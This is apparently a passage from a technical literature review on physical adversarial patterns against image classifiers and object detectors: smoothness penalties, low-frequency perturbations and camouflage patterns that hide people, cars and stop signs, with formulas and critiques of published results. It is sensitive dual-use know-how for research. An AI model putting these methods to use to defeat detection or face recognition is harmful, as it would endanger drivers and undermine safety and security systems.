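In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) use the term total variation for a penalty on squared differences. They optimize a background pattern that hides objects placed in front of it, and they divide the pattern into a grid of 16 tiles so that different tiles can be optimized on different detectors. An ordinary penalty left visible seams between the tiles, so they increased the penalty's weight near each seam. The weight rises to $\delta$ times its normal value at the seam, and $\delta$ is also the distance in pixels over which the extra weight applies.

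They then found that the pattern was smooth in only one direction and added a "bi-directional" term, which sums the squared difference from each pixel to its neighbour and from the neighbour back to the pixel. These two squares are always equal, so the printed formula only doubles the weight of the penalty. The smoother pattern they show must come from this extra weight or from code that differs from the formula.

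Singh and colleagues object that ordinary TV constrains the whole pattern from the first step, before the optimizer has found anything useful. Their version penalizes the difference between two neighbouring pixels only if both have moved more than a threshold away from a reference value, so smoothing begins only where the pattern has become strong. In their tests the mean TV was 39.31 with no penalty, 19.39 with the ordinary penalty and 20.93 with the thresholded one, so adding the threshold reduced smoothness only slightly.

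Dimitriu and colleagues compare each pixel with all the others in a surrounding block of $k$ by $k$ pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{smooth} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{\sum_{n,m}(T_{i,j}-T_{i+n,j+m})^2}$$

where $T$ is the texture, $W$ and $H$ are its width and height, and $n$ and $m$ run over the block. Their default, $k=3$, covers a pixel's eight neighbours, and a larger block extends the penalty to coarser variation.

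The eight-neighbour version penalises gradual edges less than sharp ones. For each row that a vertical edge crosses, the penalty before division by $WH$ is 3.46 for a step and 2.70 for the four-step ramp. The ramp's penalty is 22% lower than the step's. Under plain TV the two are equal, and under squared differences the ramp's is 75% lower.

The total variation (TV) weights in these papers are not comparable. Dimitriu and colleagues settle on a weight of 0.1 for TV averaged over pixels, while Lian and colleagues settle on 9 for TV summed over pixels. Drawing the same design at twice the resolution doubles the length of its edges in pixels, which doubles the TV sum but halves the TV average.

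### Tests on screen and in simulation

An ablation removes one part of a method and measures how the results change. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for a patch called AdvAD in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They optimized the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and also tested it on SSD, a detector not used in the optimization. In this digital test, software pasted the patch onto photographs. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which averages AP over all object classes.

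In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation in the driving simulator CARLA for a texture that covers a car. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

| Test | Models attacked | With TV penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, digital (mAP in %, lower means a stronger attack) | YOLOv5 | 23.61 | 25.04 |
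| | Faster R-CNN | 29.27 | 37.81 |
| | SSD | 32.08 | 31.87 |
| Liu and colleagues, simulated (ASR in %, higher means a stronger attack) | Models used in the optimization | 76.81 | 63.67 |
| | Convolutional networks | 82.08 | 67.90 |
| | Vision transformers | 79.99 | 66.45 |

In AdvAD, the total variation penalty has its largest effect on Faster R-CNN. With a plain grey patch, that detector's mAP is 46.95%. The optimized pattern lowers it by a further 17.7 points with the penalty and 9.1 points without it, so the penalty accounts for about half of the pattern's effect beyond covering part of the object. On SSD, removing the penalty strengthened the attack by 0.2 points, too little to count as a real difference.

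Resizing might explain the gain. The test used no camera, so the gain cannot come from the patch surviving a lens better, but the software still has to shrink the 300-pixel-wide patch file by different amounts to fit objects of different sizes in images 416 pixels wide. Fine detail that misleads a detector at one size may vanish or alias at another. Zhu and colleagues also say that patches made without the penalty are less robust in the physical world, but they report only digital scores in their ablation.

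Liu and colleagues found a more consistent benefit, of 13 to 14 percentage points for all three groups of models. Their simulated cameras stood between 5 and 40 metres from the car, so the texture's scale in the image varied eightfold, which should favour coarse patterns. But their renderer samples the texture by bilinear interpolation. If its filter does not widen with distance, some of the benefit may come from suppressing aliased detail that works only in the simulator. They printed only the full version, for a 1:18 scale model car, so their physical results do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

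The same study shows how a TV penalty can damage a pattern. Each camera view shows only part of the car, so the attack loss updates only the visible part of the texture, while the penalty smooths the whole texture. This would gradually erase useful patterns on the hidden side, so Liu and colleagues block updates to the parts that are out of view. Without this safeguard, the success rate on the models used in the optimization fell from 76.81% to 66.56%, only about 3 percentage points higher than with no penalty.

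Dimitriu and colleagues got mixed results from the smoothness penalty when they attacked YOLOv8 with a camouflaged truck rendered in Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine. With a loss that only lowers the confidence scores, adding the penalty weakened the attack slightly, raising AP from 0.028 to 0.037. When the loss also included a term that reduces the overlap between predicted boxes and the truck, the penalty appeared to help, lowering AP from 0.019 to 0.010.

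That apparent gain is doubtful. For the version with the overlap term but no smoothness penalty, the AP and detection-rate tables list the same six numbers, one for each detector, to four decimal places. No other version in the ablation has matching rows, so one row is probably a copying error. If the error is in the AP table, the comparison that favours the penalty has no valid baseline.

Dimitriu and colleagues' test of different TV weights is more informative. The attack worked best with weights between 0.01 and 1. Above 1 it weakened, and at 100 the texture was almost plain black, as expected, since a single flat colour has a TV of zero. For weights below 0.01, they mainly warn that the texture may look noisy and unrealistic.

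The penalty seems to help most when nothing else in the method removes fine detail. This fits the results of Bagley and colleagues, who found that it made a negligible difference to their patches of grouped pixels.

### Tests with printed patterns

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, tested the penalty on printed patterns designed for the ground around parked aircraft. They made patterns with penalty weights of 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150, photographed the prints with 1:400 scale model aircraft, and measured how confidently SSD detected 18 aircraft.

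They conclude that a total variation weight at or near zero leaves the pattern too rough, so it is less effective when photographed, and that a very large weight simplifies the pattern so much that it no longer fools the detector. With their chosen weight of 1.5, SSD detected none of the 18 aircraft, although its average confidence had been 0.996 without a pattern.

This is direct physical evidence that a moderate penalty can help, but it covers only one detector. The weights are mostly a factor of ten apart, so the best value could be well above or below 1.5. Patterns optimized with the same weight can also differ in strength by chance, so a sweep needs several patterns per weight to separate that variation from the effect of smoothing.

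The TV penalty cannot explain most of the method's success. Lian and colleagues also tested patches made with the method of Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, which includes the same kind of penalty. The Swin Transformer detector found the bare aircraft with an average confidence of 0.998. Those patches lowered its confidence only to 0.982, while the new patterns lowered it to 0.022. The new patterns surround the aircraft, whereas the older patches cover a small part of it, and this difference in placement and area is a more likely explanation than smoothness.

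Singh and colleagues measured the penalty's drawbacks as well as its benefits. They studied a system that registers people from printed photographs, so they altered an eyeglass-shaped region of a face image, printed the whole image and photographed the print. Averaged over four attack algorithms, 30% of the attacks that had worked digitally still worked after printing when no penalty was used, compared with 36% with ordinary TV and 39% with the thresholded version. Ordinary TV raised the rate for every algorithm, but by less than 1 percentage point for one and by nearly 13 for another.

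The ordinary TV penalty also reduced the number of attacks that worked before printing. In digital tests on models not used in the optimization, the thresholded version had a mean success rate 2.88 times that of ordinary TV and 1.80 times that of no penalty, so ordinary TV achieved about 63% of the success rate without a penalty. The thresholded version improved results both on screen and in print. Ordinary TV lost more on screen than it gained in print, if printing affects these transfer attacks in the same way as the others.

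These printed tests probably understate the value of smoothness. A smooth pattern should have its greatest advantage in distant or blurred images, but the camera moved along an arc about 15 cm from the print, and Singh and colleagues discarded blurry photographs before scoring. They also tested only 10 printed examples for each combination of methods.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, tried TV for small stickers worn on the face. They report that it worked less well than a simpler method for preparing patterns for physical use, but give no figures for the comparison. The simpler method shrinks the pattern to half its size at every optimization step and enlarges it again by bilinear interpolation. In every frame of a frontal video, a printed sticker made this way stopped the face recognition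 model FaceNet from identifying its wearer.

Rescaling is a stricter constraint than a TV penalty. Averaging pairs of pixels turns 0, 1, 0, 1 into a uniform 0.5, even if the alternation helped the attack. Under a TV penalty, the optimizer can keep the alternation if it lowers the attack loss by enough, even if a camera would remove it. Rescaling also softens sharp edges that TV leaves unchanged, turning 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1. Wei and colleagues add that the smoother pattern still works if the wearer places the sticker a few pixels out of position. They do not report the weight of the TV penalty, so a poorly chosen weight could explain why it did worse.

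## Restricting perturbations to low frequencies, 2018 to 2022

A frequency restriction removes fine detail from a pattern even when the detail helps the attack, whereas a total variation penalty leaves detail that helps enough. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tried frequency restrictions on digital attacks, which make small changes across a whole image file. They found that with coarse changes an attacker could need thousands fewer queries to a model and could get past defences designed to remove fine noise. None of the groups printed their images, so the results apply to patches only indirectly.

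### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves, one for each pair of a horizontal and a vertical frequency. For one colour channel $X$ of an image $d$ pixels wide and high, the amount of the wave with horizontal frequency number $u$ and vertical frequency number $v$ is

$$C(u,v) = a_u\,a_v \sum_{m,\,n} X(m,n)\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi u\,(m+\tfrac12)}{d}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi v\,(n+\tfrac12)}{d}\right)$$

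where $m$ and $n$ number the pixel columns and rows from 0 to $d-1$, and the constants $a_u$ and $a_v$ keep the total squared size the same. A frequency number of $k$ means $k/2$ cycles across the image, so $u=v=0$ is a flat tone and the highest numbers alternate almost from pixel to pixel. The inverse transform turns the coefficients $C$ back into exactly the same image.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, searched only the lowest coefficients. They kept a fraction $r$ of the frequencies in each direction and set the rest of the perturbation's coefficients to zero. With $r = 1/8$ and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 28 frequencies remain in each direction, which leaves

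$$3 \times 28 \times 28 = 2{,}352 \quad \text{of} \quad 3 \times 224 \times 224 = 150{,}528$$

dimensions, or one in 64. The finest horizontal wave left has 13.5 cycles across the image, about 17 pixels per cycle. A camera blur with $\sigma = 1$ pixel would leave 93% of its contrast.

### Why coarse guesses need fewer queries

Guo and colleagues studied black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model and learns only from its outputs. These attacks try random changes and keep the ones that help. A short calculation shows when restricting those changes is useful.

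Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's loss, $q$ the fraction of dimensions kept, and $\rho$ the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in those dimensions. For small steps of equal length, a random step within the kept dimensions typically changes the loss by

$$\sqrt{\rho / q}$$

times as much as a random step in the full space. If the gradient were spread evenly over all frequencies, $\rho$ would equal $q$ and the smaller space would bring no benefit. With $q = 1/64$ and a quarter of the gradient in the low frequencies, each guess has four times the effect. An attacker who knows the gradient doesn't need to guess, and the restriction multiplies the effect of that attacker's best small step by $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is never more than 1.

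A white-box test by Guo and colleagues gives a rough value for $\rho$. Attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, succeeded every time both with all frequencies and with $r = 1/8$, but the restricted attack needed 2.5 times the mean squared change. Its typical change was still only about 2 brightness levels out of 255. If the loss were linear, the 2.5-fold ratio would mean that about 40% of the gradient lies in one sixty-fourth of the dimensions, and that a random coarse step is about five times as effective as an unrestricted one. With $r = 1/32$, which leaves 147 dimensions, the success rate fell to 56%.

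Restricting perturbations to low frequencies substantially reduced the number of queries needed. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it step by step towards the original photograph. Its median fell from 4,020 queries to 1,128, with $r$ chosen separately for each image. A second attack estimates the gradient from random samples and aims for a chosen class. Its median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444, with $r = 1/2$.

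The first of these comparisons overstates the effect of restricting frequency. Guo and colleagues also fixed the step size in the low-frequency boundary attack, which let it make one query per round instead of two. Counted in rounds, the median falls from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8, the same as in the second attack. The restriction may make the fixed step size workable, in which case it also accounts for some of the remaining reduction in queries.

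*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) drew the boundary attack's random steps from Perlin noise, a soft, cloudy texture from computer graphics, instead of choosing each pixel independently. The attack used only the model's top label and had 15,000 queries to make the model predict a chosen class with a limited change to the photograph. Changing only the noise raised the success rate from 33% to 57%.

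Perlin noise even helped an attack that only guessed. After 1,000 guesses per image against the five most robust models in a 2018 competition, the median distance between the original image and a misclassified version was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise.

Low-frequency changes also got through defences that transform the input. Guo and colleagues put JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits per colour in front of the classifier. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version reduced its changes to about 8 brightness levels on average within 30,000 queries, without using information about which transformation the defence applied. Brunner and colleagues explain that high-frequency patterns "are often dampened by spatial transforms", which applies equally to cameras.

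### A smaller search space or the low frequencies themselves?

Keeping only low frequencies also shrinks the search space, so either change could explain the gain. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two by comparing four masks on the cosine coefficients. The masks kept the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection, and all four kept the same number of coefficients. For images 299 pixels wide, the main setting kept 128 by 128 coefficients per colour, or 18.3% of the total. If the gain came from the smaller search space, the four masks should have worked about equally well.

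They ran a many-step gradient attack that had won a 2017 competition on 1,000 images. They tested it against an undefended classifier, an adversarially trained one, and the same adversarially trained model behind each of the competition's four best defences: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, geometric changes such as zoom and rotation, and median smoothing.

The low-frequency mask always beat the other three, so the advantage comes from the low frequencies and not from the smaller space. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking and enlarging it, gave similar results. Whether low frequencies also beat an unrestricted attack depended on the model:

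| Attack | Low-frequency attack compared with unrestricted attack |
|---|---|
| White-box, undefended model | Weaker |
| White-box, adversarially trained model | Stronger with one step or a chosen class, about equal with ten steps and any wrong class |
| Adversarially trained model behind a defence the attack did not account for | Much stronger |
| Transfer to defended models | Stronger for any wrong class, but both fail for a chosen class |
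| Transfer between undefended models | No better |

Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks succeeded about as often on adversarially trained models as on undefended ones. The trained denoiser, which had won the competition, added no protection against them. They conclude that adversarial training had reduced the models' vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies. On this account, low-frequency perturbations are no more damaging in general, but the defences protected less against them.

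The linear estimate does not explain the gain in white-box attacks on the adversarially trained model, because it predicts that restricting frequencies can only hurt an attacker who has the gradient. The perturbations here were much larger, up to 16 levels out of 255 when any wrong class counted as success and 32 when the attacker chose the class. Over such distances the gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide, perhaps especially in its highest-frequency components.

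The same experiment on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, showed no benefit. The white-box success rate against an adversarially trained model fell steadily from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with only 4 in each direction. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small images lack a rich enough range of frequencies.

Low-frequency perturbations were also easier to see. At the bound of 16/255, unrestricted changes were imperceptible in the examples shown, but those limited to 128 or fewer frequencies in each direction were visible, although a standing woman was still recognisable. The bound limits each pixel separately, so it doesn't prevent neighbouring changes from adding up to a visible blotch. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) later left low frequencies out of its attacks because changes there were perceptible.

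### Coarse changes to faces, from a robust source model

In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) wanted to alter photographs posted online so that face recognition systems could not match them. Websites usually compress such photographs as JPEGs, which weakens fine changes.

The first experiment tested a hard frequency cut-off with ordinary classifiers, removing the highest frequencies from a perturbation computed on one model and applying it to another. With JPEG compression, the restricted perturbation worked better than the full one, but without compression it worked worse.

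They therefore computed the perturbation on an adversarially trained model, which relies more on low frequencies. Its gradient is already coarse, so the attack needs no filter. To add middle frequencies, they used a second model with milder adversarial training. The attack follows the sum of the two models' gradients, with a weight of 0.6 on the second.

The table gives success rates for transfer to one face recognition model, using their strongest basic attack. The success rate is the drop in the number of correctly matched images, as a percentage of all images.

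| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary source model | Robust source, mostly low frequencies | Both robust sources, low and middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 255 | 33.28 | 59.08 | 89.35 |
| 8 of 255 | 11.88 | 9.05 | 36.38 |

The low-frequency source outperformed the ordinary one on all nine target models in this dataset at the larger bound, but did worse on eight of the nine at the smaller bound. Low-frequency changes seem to need more contrast to be the better choice, at least in this setting.

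The combined attack performed best in every comparison, but it is unclear why. It uses two source models, and attacks computed on several models often transfer better regardless of their frequencies. Comparing it with an attack computed on two low-frequency models would have shown how much the middle frequencies contribute.

On another target model, the combined attack succeeded on 96.87% of images without compression and 95.86% with strong compression, compared with 68.00% and 67.57% for an attack with a hard low-frequency cut-off. The gap was already nearly 29 points without compression, so the gain must come mainly from better transfer rather than resistance to JPEG.

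### Later evidence on which frequencies matter

The early results suggested that standard models are weak at high frequencies and that adversarial training moves the weakness to low ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* supports this for CIFAR-10. When noise occupied only the very lowest frequencies, the standard model made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. The paper also explains that removing high frequencies is a poor defence because standard models are sensitive to nearly every frequency, so an attacker can look for errors among those that remain.

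Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the account fails for larger images. They restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best on standard models and low-frequency ones on adversarially trained models. On ImageNet, standard models were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the whole spectrum. The difference between the datasets remained when Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs, which suggests that image content matters as well as size.

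This qualifies what Sharma and colleagues found. Their adversarially trained model was trained on perturbations computed against other models, while Maiya and colleagues trained theirs on perturbations computed against the model itself. Sharma and colleagues also used a higher perturbation bound, 16/255 rather than 4/255. The low-frequency gap may therefore occur with only one kind of adversarial training. The lower bound may also explain why Maiya and colleagues call low-frequency changes to larger images imperceptible.

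The frequencies at which a model is vulnerable also depend on its architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed attacked and clean images through the same low-pass filter and compared a model's accuracy on them. For convolutional networks, the accuracies differed only once the filter let middle and high frequencies through. For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of square tiles, they already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies.

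Coarse patterns might then work better on transformer-based detectors, but the evidence comes from classifiers of small images. The filter also blurs the whole picture, not just the perturbation. If a convolutional network already fails to recognize heavily blurred clean images, an attack can't lower its accuracy much further, which could hide a weakness at low frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that models trained on Tiny ImageNet were much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, whereas Chen and colleagues report that convolutional networks on that dataset are weak at middle and high frequencies.

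Two studies of models that take both images and text seem to disagree about whether the frequency of a perturbation matters. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added equally strong noise at different frequencies and found that accuracy fell most at the frequencies each model was most sensitive to. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) optimized attacks with changes of up to 8/255 against Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. Low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79% of 400 examples, high-frequency attacks on 82% and unrestricted attacks on 81%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

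The results are compatible because noise shows which frequencies disturb a model most easily, while a strong optimized attack may succeed in any band where it has enough room to change the image. A patch is an optimized attack that makes large changes, so the second study is more relevant to patches.

Researchers still disagree about how much low frequencies matter for transfer. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues that earlier work concentrated too much on low frequencies and that disrupting high ones also helps. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), perturbations made through an image generator transferred well and were much more concentrated at low frequencies than those of rival methods. But the generator also changes other properties of the perturbations, so this result does not show that low frequencies caused the transfer.

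### What carries over to print

The tests with transformed inputs come closest to printing, because a camera and a detector's software also resize, compress and smooth a pattern. Coarse changes survived these transformations even when the attack was not designed for them. The JPEG test by Zhang, Yi and colleagues is especially relevant because it used undefended models, as most patch studies do. The restriction to low frequencies helped the attack when the images were compressed before reaching the model, but hurt it otherwise. This fits the earlier calculation, in which smoothness helps a printed pattern because more of it survives the blur.

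The advantage of low-frequency perturbations against adversarially trained models is less likely to matter for ordinary detectors, which have no such training. In digital tests, restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not improve transfer between undefended classifiers, so there is little reason to expect a coarse patch to fool more kinds of ordinary detector than a finer one, unless the camera loses the finer patch's detail.

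A black-to-white edge in a patch is a change of 255 levels, compared with 16 in most of the tests by Sharma and colleagues. The face results suggest that larger changes favour coarse patterns, but extending that trend from 16 levels to 255 is a guess.

A patch covers only part of the image, so whether its pattern counts as low-frequency depends on how large the patch appears. Two broad cycles across a shirt look coarse to a person. If the shirt spans 100 pixels, each cycle is 50 pixels long, well within the limit that Guo and colleagues set with $r = 1/8$. If the shirt is further away and spans 20 pixels, each cycle is 10 pixels long and the same limit would remove the pattern.

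Restricting a patch to low frequencies also makes the attack harder by leaving fewer numbers to adjust. In the earlier distance example, only very coarse patterns, of about 2 cycles, kept most of their contrast at 20 metres. A patch limited to 2 cycles in each direction has 5 cosine coefficients per direction, or 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 numbers in three colours. Guo and colleagues' attack began to fail often when it had 147 numbers, and it had to fool the model on only one image at a time. A patch with 75 numbers has to work on many people and backgrounds, although it can set each number to a much larger value.

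## Camouflage by style transfer, reference images and imitated wear, 2018 to 2025

Total variation penalties and frequency limits make a pattern smooth or coarse, but a coarse pattern can still look out of place. From 2018, researchers also tried to make patterns resemble everyday things, such as graffiti, stains, printed pictures or camouflage cloth. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the design the researcher fixes before optimization.

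### Stickers that look like vandalism

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, wanted a classifier to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They reasoned that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it, so stickers shaped like graffiti would "hide in the human psyche". They computed the stickers by solving

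$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}\big[J(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*)\big]$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $J$ is small when it outputs the target class $y^*$. The mask $M$ is 1 where a sticker goes and 0 elsewhere. Each $x_i$ is an image of the sign, $T_i$ moves the stickers with the sign, and $NPS$ again penalizes unprintable colours. Many of the images were real photographs from different distances and angles, because simulated changes can miss physical effects.

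Eykholt and colleagues decided where to place the stickers by first optimizing a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrates it in a few places. They then put a graffiti-like mask over those places and optimized again. The mask fixes the stickers' shape and position, and the second optimization sets their colours. The formula has no term that rewards looking like graffiti, so the resemblance has to come from the mask.

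Stickers forming the words "LOVE" and "HATE" on a real stop sign made the classifier read it as a speed-limit sign in 10 of 15 photographs, each taken from a different combination of distance and angle, at 5 to 40 feet. Stickers resembling abstract art succeeded in all 15. Four of the lettering's five failures were at 5 feet, and it worked in every photograph from 15 feet or more, so it did not depend on detail visible only at close range.

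In a drive-by test at up to 20 mph, the abstract design, which looks less like ordinary graffiti than the lettering does, succeeded in 84.8% of sampled frames. Eykholt and colleagues report no such test for the lettering. They cropped the sign out of each image by hand, and with randomly placed crops the abstract design's success rate fell to about 70%. They did not test whether people found either design suspicious.

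### AdvCam and the style loss

A mask controls only the outline of a pattern. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used style transfer to control the pattern's texture and colours as well. Style transfer repaints one image in the style of another, for example by making a clean sign look rusty. In the paper's method, AdvCam, the attacker chooses a region to alter and a style image to imitate, and the optimizer can change any pixel inside the region.

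The style loss compares images through a neural network's feature channels. Each channel is a map of how strongly one feature, such as a colour or a type of edge, appears at each position. For channels $F_a$ and $F_b$, the Gram matrix has the entry

$$G_{ab} = \sum_{p} F_a(p)\,F_b(p)$$

where $p$ runs over all positions. The entry is large when the two features are strong in the same places. The style loss adds up the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the style image and the pattern, over all the convolutional layers of the network.

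Suppose channel A responds to brown and channel B to vertical streaks, and each map has four positions:

| Image | Channel A | Channel B | $G_{AA}$ | $G_{AB}$ | $G_{BB}$ | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style image with brown streaks | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Brown streaks in other places | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Brown patches beside colourless streaks | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

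The second image has a loss of zero even though every streak has moved. The third has the right amounts of brown and of streaks, but none of the streaks are brown. Its loss is 8 because $G_{AB}$ appears twice in the matrix and is off by 2 each time. The style loss therefore requires the streaks to be brown but does not constrain their positions, so the optimizer can put stains where they mislead the classifier.

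The style loss does not require smoothness. If the style image is tree bark, the pattern must reproduce the bark's fine texture, including detail that a distant camera would not capture. Duan and colleagues add a total variation penalty and recommend it for printed patterns. This penalty may conflict with the style loss when the style is rough.

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

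where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the style loss and $\mathcal{L}_m$ the smoothness penalty. The content loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ compares the deeper features of the altered and original images position by position, so it helps to keep the lettering on a sign in place. It is optional if the region contains nothing worth preserving. The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen class and less confident in the true one.

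The weight $\lambda$ sets how much camouflage the optimizer trades for attack strength. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, lowering the adversarial loss by 0.1 is worthwhile if the camouflage losses rise by less than 100. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, that limit is 1,000. Duan and colleagues started at 1,000 and raised the weight in steps of 1,000 until the attack worked, so each pattern kept as much of its camouflage as this search allowed.

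For printed patterns, AdvCam's formula uses the worst-case loss over random rotations, sizes, colour shifts and backgrounds, while EOT uses the average. A pattern with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 under three conditions has a lower average than one with 0.4 in all three, but a higher maximum, so the second is better by AdvCam's measure.

### How well AdvCam worked

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, raising $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate by up to 20%. Enlarging the disguised area from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120 increased it by up to 40%. Enlarging the area may therefore strengthen an attack more than weakening the disguise by raising $\lambda$.

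A second digital test used 150 photographs, each with a chosen wrong class. Duan and colleagues optimized the attacks on one VGG-19 classifier and tested them on another, separately trained one. AdvCam produced 122 working examples (81%), a many-step attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 produced 132 (88%), and an undisguised patch produced 101 (67%). The undisguised patch covered a smaller area, so its lower rate is not evidence that camouflage makes an attack stronger. In a survey, 130 people judged AdvCam's images natural about as often as those from the many-step attack.

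The printed tests are much less informative. Duan and colleagues made a wood texture that the classifier labeled a street sign, a logo that caused it to label a jersey an Irish terrier, and stains that caused it to label a street sign a barbershop. They took 20 photographs from various angles and distances, but they show successful examples and give no success rate, so we can't judge how reliably AdvCam works when printed and photographed. The comparison attack needed changes of 128 levels to work on the wood texture and failed on the jersey even at that strength, which supports their argument that small changes are too weak for print.

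### Staying close to a chosen picture

Style transfer keeps a picture's texture and discards its layout. Other methods start from a complete picture, such as a dog or a cartoon face, and try to keep all of it recognizable.

In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) set a hard limit on how far the pattern can differ from a reference picture. After each optimization step, they reset any pixel that differs from the picture by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest permitted value. They also fix where the patterns go on a mask, shirt and trousers, and the optimizer controls only the deviations from the picture. Kurakin and colleagues put the same kind of limit on changes to a photograph, but here the picture is printed on clothing.

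The attack on Faster R-CNN used eight patterns per person in 1,080 simulated images. The detector found a standing person in 98% of images with plain clothes, 96% with ordinary pictures in the same eight places, and 7% with the optimized patterns. The result with ordinary pictures shows that neither the presence of pictures nor the covered area explains the effect. With only three optimized patterns, the detector found the person in 39% of images.

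The patterns also worked when printed. Volunteers wearing them walked towards a camera while changing posture, and the detector recognized a person in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. Huang and colleagues found that the attack weakened with distance, steep angles, dim light and motion blur. This should be expected when a pattern has to stay close to a picture, because blur removes the fine part of the deviations first and leaves the coarse picture, which has almost no effect on the detector.

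It is unclear how much the limit $\epsilon$ weakens the attack, because Huang and colleagues' comparisons vary the simulated deformations and the parts of the detector under attack, but not $\epsilon$. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) repeats the claim that these patterns blend seamlessly into clothing, but Huang and colleagues report no human ratings to support it. Legitimate Adversarial Patches, a 2021 method, also keeps a patch close to a chosen picture and trains it in two stages.

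Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, object that a car painted with one of Huang and colleagues' patterns visibly contains a bird's head, which draws attention. They paint a car with a picture that could plausibly be there, such as a smiling face, and replace the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \|(\beta E + 1)\odot(T_{adv} - T_0)\|_2^2$$

Here $T_0$ is the car's texture with the original picture, $T_{adv}$ is the altered texture, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. $E$ is 1 along the picture's edges and 0 elsewhere. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 8$, the weight at an edge is 9, and after squaring, the penalty for a change there is 81 times the penalty for the same change elsewhere. The outlines of the face therefore stay fairly intact, and most of the changes fall in the areas between them.

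Wang and colleagues' attack loss works on an attention map, which marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a classifier's output. The loss weakens the marked regions and breaks them up, on the theory that different models rely on similar parts of an object. The researchers tested the textures in a driving simulator on four classifiers not used in the optimization, and the table averages the four accuracies. The similarity score, SSIM, equals 1 when two images are identical.

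| What the optimizer minimized | Mean accuracy of the classifiers | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unpainted car) | 65.1% | – |
| Picture penalty only | 58.2% | 0.999 |
| Attack loss and picture penalty | 39.5% | 0.755 |
| Attack loss only | 36.3% | 0.691 |

The picture penalty weakened the attack by about 3 percentage points and made the texture only slightly more similar to the original. Simply painting a picture on the car accounted for nearly 7 points of the total drop, which is a reason to compare such attacks with a car painted with a harmless picture as well as with a bare car. A larger penalty weight brought the texture closer to the original but weakened the attack.

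For a physical test, Wang and colleagues stuck printed camouflage on a toy car and took 144 photographs. The accuracy of the classifier Inception-V3 fell from 58% to 32%, while the detection rate of YOLOv5 fell much less, from 100% to 92%. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 106 people, who judged this camouflage more natural than three earlier kinds, including that of Huang and colleagues.

### DAP's similarity loss and its ablation

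Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, made a patch for T-shirts that resembles a chosen picture, usually a dog. Their Dynamic Adversarial Patch appeared at the CVPR conference in 2024. The researcher chooses the picture, and the optimizer can change every pixel while minimizing

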